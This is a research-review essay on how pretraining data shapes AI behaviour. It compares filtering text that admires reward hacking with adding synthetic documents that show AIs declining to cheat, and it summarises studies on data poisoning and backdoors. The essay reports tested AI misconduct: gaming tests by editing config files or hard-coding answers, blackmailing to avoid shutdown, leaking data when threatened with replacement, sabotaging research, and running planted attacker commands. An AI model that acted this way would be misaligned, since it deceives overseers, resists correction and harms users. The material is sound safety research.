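Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Sonnet made the results worse. The filtered models then scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered ones, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents, and that a classifier may learn to recognise harm more easily from labelled examples than from a definition in a prompt. Both problems would probably be worse for admiration, where the difficult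 cases are sarcasm and understatement that a model writing test documents may never produce.

The team chose to filter with the small model alone. At a threshold of 0.939, the pretrained model's accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the pretrained model's advantage over chance. The team found no significant drop at that threshold in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

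This effect is real but small, at 2.9 percentage points in a model that already knew little about weapons, and it concerns knowledge of a subject rather than a disposition. The team ends the study by suggesting, without having tested it, that developers could filter out research papers that describe effective strategies for reward hacking, along with documents that encourage it, which might leave models less able and less inclined to do it.

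### Removing passages instead of pages

The obvious way to filter the student's blog post is to delete the gloating and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to remove medical knowledge without damaging knowledge of biology. They either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

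Removing tokens worked better than removing documents, since the models lost less biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

However, when Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing text more aggressively and training larger models, but performance on everything else fell somewhat. Labelling whole sentences worked only slightly less well than labelling individual tokens, which is encouraging for filtering by stance, since people can judge a sentence's tone more easily than a word's. But praise for cheating and details of how to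 do it often appear in the same sentence, as in "the beautiful part is that the grader never opens the file". Nobody seems to have tried filtering passages by the attitude they express.

### Replacing text and checking the result

The developer should replace the text it removes. Otherwise the model trains on less material, and the developer cannot tell whether any change came from the filtering or from the smaller dataset. The best replacements are similar pages that don't present cheating as admirable, such as those that the keyword search flagged and the classifier cleared. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find may have few such pages left to add. Pages that don't present cheating as admirable have some training value even if they look like junk. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text gave better results than the filtered datasets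 once the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

To audit the filter, people should read samples of what it removed and what it kept. The removed sample gives a decent estimate of precision. Targets the filter missed are harder to find. In the worked example, 725 remain among 994,730 documents, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about half the time. Reviewers would do better to sample heavily from pages that scored just below the threshold and from sites known for this kind of writing.

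Even a filter that matches its definition perfectly may remove the wrong text, because a page that looks harmful may not change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could predict if training on a given dataset would make another model misbehave in a given way. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, where guessing would score 50%. A system that combined a model's reading of the dataset with data from earlier training runs reached 69.7%.

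The researchers also used that system to filter ordinary chat data. Models trained on the filtered data chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests, but in open-ended conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. The datasets were small and used for fine-tuning, so the results could differ for pretraining. Still, the only convincing way to test a cheating filter is to train a model on the filtered text and measure how often it games its tasks.

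### Whether the leftovers matter

At the same rates, a corpus of a billion documents would retain 725,000 targets. That number looks alarming in light of research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text, which was 0.00016% for the largest model with 250 documents.

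Planted behaviour can also survive the training that turns a model into an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus taught models to run an attacker's command when they saw a certain kind of file path. After full post-training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was tested 32 times on each prompt and ran the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts. Some effect remained when the planted text was only 0.0005% of the corpus.

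A habit of gaming tasks differs from these triggers in two ways. First, nothing else in the corpus shows what should follow a nonsense phrase, so a few hundred examples are enough to teach a trigger, whereas stories about admired cheats compete with a vast amount of text in which people do the work properly. When planted text contradicts what a model has already learned, its effect seems to depend heavily on its share of the text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models and found that they preferred a false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the relevant text was false, and 27–33% when half was.

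Second, ordinary training rarely changes a triggered behaviour, because the trigger never appears. The poisoned agents almost never ran the attacker's command on normal prompts, so post-training had little to correct. A general tendency to cheat would show up in ordinary tasks, where post-training could weaken it, or strengthen it if a flawed grader rewards cheating.

Graf and colleagues tested a preference with no trigger, which is closer to a tendency. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.001% of the training text, these raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Most of this shift disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning, which left the figure at 53.6%, against 51.3% for a model that had never seen the planted text.

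Training can also change a model's answers far more than its actions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game that depended on the same facts, the training made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common. A model that picked up the view that cheating is clever might similarly act on it only occasionally.

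The closest evidence on a diffuse habit suggests the opposite. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. One set portrayed users as mostly exploiting others. When these documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed that view 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

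Behaviour also changed, at least when a model was trained only on the exploitative set. In a simulated fishery, that model took an average of 23.3 tons of fish in the first month, while its partners took 10 each, and it privately planned to mislead them in every run. The fishery also collapsed with a model trained on a version of the documents that avoided describing how assistants behave. Text about exploitative people can therefore make a model more exploitative. But the training on these documents came after pretraining, and the documents all made the same point, unlike scattered forum posts. Kumar and colleagues also did not measure gaming on tasks.

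A developer also can't assume that adding clean text always dilutes the bad text. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 5,000 or 9,000 poisoned fine-tuning examples had no effect on their own, but mixing in clean examples made models answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger, the name Michael. In a related experiment, a planted preference for owls appeared only when the poisoned data included the trigger name and the researchers added clean data.

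The share of admiring text probably matters more than the number of documents. If so, the admiring text that remains after filtering in the worked example would be a minor problem, because the filter cuts its share from 0.5% to about 0.07%. But the same reasoning weakens the case for filtering, since 0.5% may also be too little to teach the habit. Filtering helps only if the effect is noticeably larger at 0.5% than at 0.07%, and no published experiment has measured that for gaming.

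## Removing text compared with adding text in a controlled experiment

Nobody has compared filtering with counterbalancing for text about cheating. The nearest experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining*, for which Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They tested whether text about dangerous AI systems makes a model choose more dangerous actions, and whether text about well-behaved ones has the opposite effect. Removing AI text helped, but adding a much smaller amount of text about well-behaved AI helped far more.

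### Four models with different reading

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Training each one from start to finish cost about $35,000. The team could not afford to repeat the runs, so it doesn't know how much the results would vary by chance.

| Model | Pretraining text | Midtraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 50 billion tokens |
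| Filtered | 453.5 billion tokens left after filtering, topped up to 500 billion | 46.6 billion left, topped up to 50 billion |
| Bad examples added | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion synthetic tokens |
| Good examples added | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 0.5 billion synthetic tokens |

The filter was a blocklist. It dropped any page that contained certain terms, including "OpenAI", "Skynet" and "large language models". Other terms counted only in pairs. For example, the filter dropped a page that mentioned a robot if it also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team checked the list against 529 pages it had labelled by hand, aiming to catch all 230 that showed AI, or some other non-human intelligence, in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the training text.

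The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The team replaced the flagged text with repeated pages from the unflagged text. The filter was crude, and it caught a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is probably unsuitable for a production model.

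Several language models wrote the added text, about 15 million documents in forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. Each described an AI in a particular situation, what it did, why it did it, and why it rejected the alternative. In one, an AI reviewing another system's code finds a subtle security flaw and reports it, even though the report will trigger an audit that could bring the reviewer itself under scrutiny. The good and bad documents covered the same situations with opposite choices, and each set made up about 1% of the training text for the model trained on it.

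### The two-choice test

The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, in each of which the model chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. In most scenarios, the misaligned action would help with almost any goal the model might have.

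Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents described the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The team asked the models every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

| Model | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
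| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering removed roughly 50 billion tokens and reduced misaligned choices by about a third on the first set of questions and nearly half on the second. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of good examples reduced misaligned choices by about 80% on the first set and about 85% on the second. Adding bad examples made the model slightly worse in the situations they described and no worse in others.

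Random guessing would score 50%, and the unfiltered model's score was not far from that. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the team averaged over both orders of the options. Of the base models (those without post-training), the unfiltered one had the strongest bias towards one position. Some of the filter's apparent benefit may therefore come from how the models handled the format rather than from what they had learned about AI.

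The comparison also favours adding text, because the added documents closely resembled the test, while the blocklist removed AI text of every kind. Even the textbook questions had the same author, format and general subject as the questions the documents were based on.

A side experiment suggests that this resemblance mattered a lot. The team tried midtraining on two collections of fiction. One contained about 5,200 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained about 29,000 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special label. Both worked much less well than the targeted documents, although the second improved the model's choices somewhat when the prompt told it to be that character. Tice and colleagues point out that much of a story is plot and scenery, and that good conduct in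 low-stakes fiction may not carry over to high-stakes decisions in models this small.

### After post-training, and with later insertion

All four models then went through the same post-training. They trained first on 2.15 million example conversations, then on about 270,000 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. The team also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were synthetic. The figures below are for the questions with matching documents.

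| Text about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 15% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 46% |

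The filter's advantage over the unfiltered model shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. It was between 6 and 10 points when a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) told the model it was an AI assistant. Adding good examples preserved a much larger advantage. When the prompt called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the model with good examples throughout 9%.

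For counterbalancing, half a billion synthetic tokens added at the very end of training worked almost as well, measured after post-training, as eleven times that many spread over the whole of training. A developer could therefore train an existing model on added documents and try several versions without repeating pretraining each time. Filtering requires pretraining from scratch if the aim is a model that never read the text.

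Strangely, the model trained with bad examples throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But adding the same kind of document late in training made the model clearly worse. The misalignment rate of the model with bad examples throughout also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of bad examples stayed the same, and the team found no obvious mistake in its set-up that would explain the drop.

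The effects persisted through further training on ordinary tasks. The team trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. An early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that such training made models revert to their behavior from before post-training, but the team withdrew that finding after a larger test.

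### Doing both, and the cost in capability

Combining filtering with added good examples helped little. When training included good examples throughout, filtering reduced misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training. After post-training, however, the rate was 16% with both methods and 13% with good examples alone. When the examples were added later in training, filtering lowered the rate after post-training by 3 or 4 percentage points, but that advantage depended on the system prompt. The team concluded that the gain does not justify the trouble of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text.

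Neither remedy did much damage to general ability, though the individual scores (percentages below) jump around.

| Model after post-training | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC-Easy) | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 48 |
| Good examples throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
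| Good examples in midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Good examples at the very end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |
| Filtered, with good examples throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 47 |

Adding good examples throughout training lowered scores by 11 points in both school science and physical common sense. When filtering was added, both losses disappeared, but the mathematics score fell by 11 points. There is no obvious reason why a filter for AI text would have that effect, so some of these changes are probably noise. The developers of the web dataset had also tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores a little. None of the seven tests measured programming or security skills, which a filter for writing about exploits would be more likely to harm.

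### How far this is from cheating on a task

The blocklist targeted text about AI and left in most writing about people cheating. It would have kept a guide to the Double Irish tax scheme, for example. It probably removed some writing about video games by accident, since players often discuss both the enemy AI and their kills, but nobody has measured how much. The filtered model's better choices are therefore little evidence of whether stories of admired human cheats have any effect.

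A few of the test questions concern gaming. In one, the model's research will be judged by a metric that is easy to game, and the model can either optimise the metric or do useful work and tell its team about the flaw. In another, confident answers earn a higher reward even when the model is unsure. The researchers did not score these questions separately, but they have released the models and the questions, so another group could do this without pretraining new models.

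Even a good score on those questions would be weak evidence about agents. Choosing option A in a one-paragraph scenario is much easier than leaving a test file alone after several failed attempts to fix the code. The models were too weak to use tools or work through long tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI later tried the same documents on a larger model that went through reinforcement learning, and found little consistent benefit outside questions like these.

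### Why adding may work better than removing

Tice and colleagues think the difference comes from what the documents show. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a tempting but harmful action and declines it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it has few examples of an AI facing such a temptation or refusing it. Filtering may make the model less likely to predict that an AI will behave badly, but it doesn't teach the model to predict good behaviour.

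The study's personality tests fit this account. On questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, the filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one and closer to random guessing, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI system was supposed to answer. The model trained with good examples scored better than the unfiltered one on manipulativeness and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of these differences.

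However, the study did not isolate the refusal's effect. The documents' resemblance to the test could explain much of the result. Isolating the refusal's effect would require another set of documents in which the AI does the right thing and no alternative comes up.

Research on toxic language gives some independent support to the idea that a model benefits from having read about what it should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. The researchers suspected that a model that rarely sees toxic language represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which would make toxic language hard to suppress without side effects.

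The researchers first tested the idea in a toy network that had to store twelve features in four dimensions. They measured each feature's "entanglement", the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction in the network and that of any other feature. A rare feature was highly entangled, but became less so as the network saw more examples of it. When language models were trained with forum text, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from the models' internal activations slightly more accurately.

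The team then compared ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which pushes a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as the model generates text. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on one of the two sets of prompts.

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
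| Supervised training | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum text made the model worse without treatment but better with any of the treatments. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% forum text and then shrank. Strong steering also harmed general language ability more in the model with forum text than in the clean one.

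By analogy, a model that has read plenty of text celebrating exploits might cheat more at first but be easier to correct. This helps only if developers do correct it, and target the right behaviour. Li and colleagues knew they wanted less toxicity and could measure it automatically. A developer whose grader accepts rigged tests would instead be rewarding cheating in a model already prone to it. The benefit also depends heavily on the correction method, since the gain from supervised training was under two points.

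### What a filtered model might fail to learn

Removing text about reward hacking could also do harm later in training. If a developer removes all of it from the pretraining data, the model will probably try reward hacks less often during reinforcement learning. But if a grader has a loophole, the model may still find it eventually, and training will then reinforce a behaviour that the pretraining text never described.

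A model trained on discussions of reward hacking could recognise the behaviour in itself. It might also have learned that reward hacking is a common fault in training, that developers dislike it, and that a model that does it isn't necessarily malicious in other ways. A broad filter would remove most writing about whether a given action by an AI is good or bad. Without that writing, the model may draw a worse conclusion about its own character from its cheating, and so generalise to worse behaviour. It may also be less likely to notice the problem and correct itself.

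An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* is relevant here, though it did not involve reward hacking. The team trained all four models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. Every model became broadly misaligned. For example, the model given good examples throughout its training recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Rates of misalignment varied, but no model did consistently better than the rest.

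This is a serious failure for counterbalancing, because the good examples improved the model's habits but did not reliably protect it once training rewarded bad behavior. If the same holds for gaming, principled-refusal documents might make an agent slower to start cheating without limiting the damage after it starts. The result also does not clearly support the objection to filtering, since the filtered model should have had the least context but was not consistently the worst.

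Using documents to supply the missing context has not worked well so far. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model adopted that belief. It defended the view in debate and under adversarial prompting, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But the belief did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model learned to hack. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during reinforcement learning did prevent it, and the model then behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

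That is discouraging for the proposal in *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*. Under that proposal, a model pretrained on text about AIs that cheat on tasks but are otherwise good might not become malicious in other ways when it learns to cheat.

Some of the same researchers have since had more success by tying bad behaviour to a specific context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special research mode, identified by an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then on harmful advice with a system prompt that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave misaligned answers 17% of the time on broad tests, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. The method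 did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour. Telling the model during training that it was meant to give harmful advice worked at least as well.

Tice and colleagues do not recommend removing all discussion of AI. O'Brien, a co-author, later called the benefit of filtering modest and said the team did not make it a central recommendation because adding good examples worked much better. A model that knew nothing about misaligned AI would also be a poor assistant for safety research or policy. The team does see a use for narrower filters, such as one that removes detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because those accounts could help a model work out when someone is watching.

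The objection is weaker against a filter that removes only text that admires reward hacking, because the model could still learn from other text what reward hacking is and why developers object to it. The objection becomes stronger again if the filter's threshold is low enough to remove much of that other text too.

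## Writing examples of principled refusal to cheat

In the controlled comparison, adding good examples helped more than removing bad text, but the added documents covered AI conduct in general. A developer who wants agents to stop rigging tests still has to decide whether the agent explains its refusal, whether the text looks like a web page or a conversation, whether it is fiction, and which AI it is about. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to these choices, but most measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, so their results apply to gaming only by analogy.

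### Good conduct with and without reasons

The most detailed evidence comes from an effort to stop Claude models from blackmailing people. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working with a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes used the affair for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behavior to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. The paper argues that, in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on its pretraining prior and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

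The team generated about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, kept only those in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained on them. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime), this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misaligned actions only slightly, from 22% to 15%.

The team then regenerated the transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant declined in every transcript, as before, but devoted more of each answer to its values and obligations. The rate fell to about 3%.

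| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set is the most interesting because it hardly resembles the tests. In it, the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to cut off without human approval. The assistant declines to name a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. This set worked as well as one 28 times its size built to resemble the tests, and it did better on a broader automated assessment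 of misbehaviour.

If the same holds for gaming, many of the added documents need not involve failing tests. One could show an agent advising an analyst who is tempted to tune a forecast to the one quarter her manager will check. Such documents would also keep a developer's tests for cheating more informative, because a model trained on near-copies of a test can pass it without behaving much differently elsewhere.

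It is less clear that the reasons themselves reduced misaligned actions. In the last step of preparing the advice set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its written principles. When they left out this step, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%. But the rewriting probably improved the judgement and advice in the answers as well as the reasons.

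In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison using three versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. The first contained only five core rules. The second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

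The explanations did the most to prevent what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. With rules alone, this happened 20% of the time in Qwen2.5-32B and 6% in Qwen3-32B. Explanations cut those rates to 2% and 0%, while subrules cut them to 12% and 2%. Rules against gaming are also easy to reinterpret. For example, an agent told not to edit the tests can decide that the configuration file that loads them isn't a test, and edit that instead.

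### Documents and conversations together

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on documents adds any benefit beyond training on ordinary example conversations. Their method, model spec midtraining, first trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents that discuss its spec, then on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

The first test was a toy problem. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on different documents, then on identical conversations that taught them the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents explained those preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's explained them by a fondness for America. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions, so the documents had determined how each copy generalized from the conversations.

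A refusal to edit a test is ambiguous in the same way. The agent might care whether the program works, or it might only have learned that test files are off limits, in which case it may still write special cases for the inputs it expects the tests to use.

In the more serious experiment, agents learn they may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent it. To counter the likely temptations, the spec explained how fear of termination distorts judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. A spec about gaming could similarly address temptations such as a deadline, a test that seems wrong, or the belief that nobody will look.

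| Model | Misconduct at the start | After conversations with written-out reasoning | After documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents totaled 41 million tokens. With them, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a comparable result. But Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it trained on very many conversations with written-out reasoning, so the documents may help less when a developer has plenty of post-training data.

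Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats while keeping the content roughly constant. They turned each of a set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, into a question and an answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant invents things.

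That advantage may matter less for gaming, since the models METR caught cheating could already say that users would object. Google DeepMind found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in a trial published in June 2026. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash towards a list of desirable traits, using two kinds of text written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. One kind was documents (forum threads, emails, papers and blog posts) about a Gemini that has the traits, and the other was single-turn conversations in which the assistant displays them. Early models trained on the documents could describe the traits well but did not reliably show them in conversation.

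The final versions did better. The team tested them on four kinds of misbehaviour in settings unlike the training data:

- endorsing the delusions of a simulated therapy client;
- breaking constraints to reach a performance target;
- leaking information or taking similar actions when threatened with a loss of autonomy;
- violating a listed trait under five turns of pressure from another model.

Conversations improved the results on all four, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Documents improved the results on most of them, and often improved them further when combined with conversations. General chat and coding ability stayed about the same.

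The performance-target test is the closest to gaming, but its results can be misread. The synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and some early models got worse at using tools, though mixing in ordinary training conversations helped. A model that can't use its tools may invent a reason for not acting, which looks like a principled refusal. Tests of a cheating remedy should therefore check that the agent still completes honest tasks.

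The documents were also much harder to get right than the conversations. The team spent many weeks without good results and often saw severe losses of ability. It suspects that one thing that eventually helped was starting from a pretrained model that had not yet had any chat training.

### Stories, descriptions and the AI's name

A story can show how a character reasons through a decision more easily than a description of a policy can. Kutasov and colleagues tried 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that act according to the constitution. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not written with blackmail or the other tests in mind.

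A later set of about 12,000 stories focused on the AI character's state of mind, such as how it handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large mixture of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and larger collections kept helping up to 350 million tokens.

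Anthropic's stories may have worked better than the rewritten classics in *Alignment Pretraining* because they focused on how the AI reaches a decision. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure this is the reason, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

The most effective non-fiction documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, much as a student might write about a country's constitution. The writing model was instructed to use a range of tones, including critical ones. A forum thread in which a user complains that the agent delayed a release because three tests were failing would fit well, as long as the agent behaves properly.

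It is harder to decide whether the documents should name the model. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Documents about Claude may therefore have little effect on an agent that a customer has renamed. The stories about AI in general were meant to change what the model expects of AIs outside the Claude character. After training, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody appears to have compared named and unnamed agents in documents about gaming. Until someone does, a developer would be wise to write documents of both kinds, since a coding agent may run under any name or none.

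### Evidence on gaming itself

Neither of the two Anthropic projects measured gaming. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not claim that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Anthropic's earlier experiment with documents about reward hacking did measure gaming, but its documents did not show an agent refusing to cheat.

A more recent experiment combines a rule against gaming with documents and conversations that apply it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of five rules. One of them forbids the model from satisfying a test, metric or checklist without doing the task, even if nobody would notice. The rule also requires the model to treat "this would pass" and "this is done" as separate questions.

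The training had three parts: 25 million tokens of documents about the rules; about 5,100 questions and answers, roughly 2,000 of them about the constitution; and a short round of reinforcement learning in which another model graded how well answers followed the constitution. The team then tested for gaming in two settings.

The trained models gamed less than the original on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on Impossible-SWEbench. School of Reward Hacks consists mostly of short writing tasks that reveal an exploitable scoring method. For instance, the model has to write a thank-you note, and the score depends on how often it uses phrases like "grateful". Impossible-SWEbench consists of repairs to real software in which a test contradicts the task, so an honest agent cannot pass. The instructions tell the agent to stop if it finds such a test.

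This split is discouraging because developers care most about the coding setting. It probably arose because the questions about the constitution were single-turn and involved no tools. Kutasov and colleagues diagnosed much the same gap in Claude 4, and reported a small benefit from adding tool definitions to safety training even when the tools had no use. Refusal documents for coding agents should probably include long work sessions, with commands, error messages and several failed attempts before the temptation to cheat comes up.

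Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons given for the rules. One constitution gave none, another said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and another derived them from loyalty to America. The models differed little after training. This is evidence against the idea that any reason will do, but it is weak evidence about good reasons. Telling a model that gaming a test would damage America's lead in AI teaches it very little about the developer who will release broken software because the test was gamed. The team also ran the character training only once for each constitution, on a single model of modest size.

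All these results come from models that had not been through long training that rewards cheating. OpenAI found that the effects of similar documents often faded after reasoning training.

### How refusal documents can backfire

A document about refusing to cheat has to mention the cheat, so it carries the same risk as text that condemns cheating. Mayne and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, "negation neglect", in which models trained on documents where a claim is labeled false come to treat it as true.

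An informal experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B tested for the same effect in reward hacking. The documents described ways to fool a coding test, such as making every comparison return true or ending the program before the checks run. One copy of the model was trained on the documents as they were, and another on versions with warnings at the start and end that the contents were false. When asked about reward hacking, both copies mentioned the tricks far more often than the original model did.

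All three models then went through reinforcement learning on 93 coding problems with faulty tests. Both copies trained on the documents began cheating, at broadly similar rates, while the original model did not. The copy trained on the warnings wrote openly in its reasoning that it didn't need a real solution because only the tests counted.

This is weak evidence that the warnings were useless, and even weaker evidence that the documents caused the cheating. Each model had only two training runs. The original model spent most of its training learning to write short answers in the right format, so it had less opportunity to find a cheat. The models that did cheat mostly hard-coded the expected answers instead of using the tricks from the documents. Adding warnings around an unchanged text is also a cruder method than writing a story in which an agent declines to cheat. Even so, it makes sense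 to describe a cheat only in enough detail for the reader to recognise it, and to spend the rest of the document on what the agent did instead.

It also makes sense to leave out stories in which the model cheats and regrets it. Khursheed and colleagues rejected any document in which the model broke one of its rules, even if the writer condemned it, but accepted documents with hypothetical violations or requests that the model refused. Kutasov and colleagues gave their writing model a similar instruction. Neither team measured the effect of this precaution.

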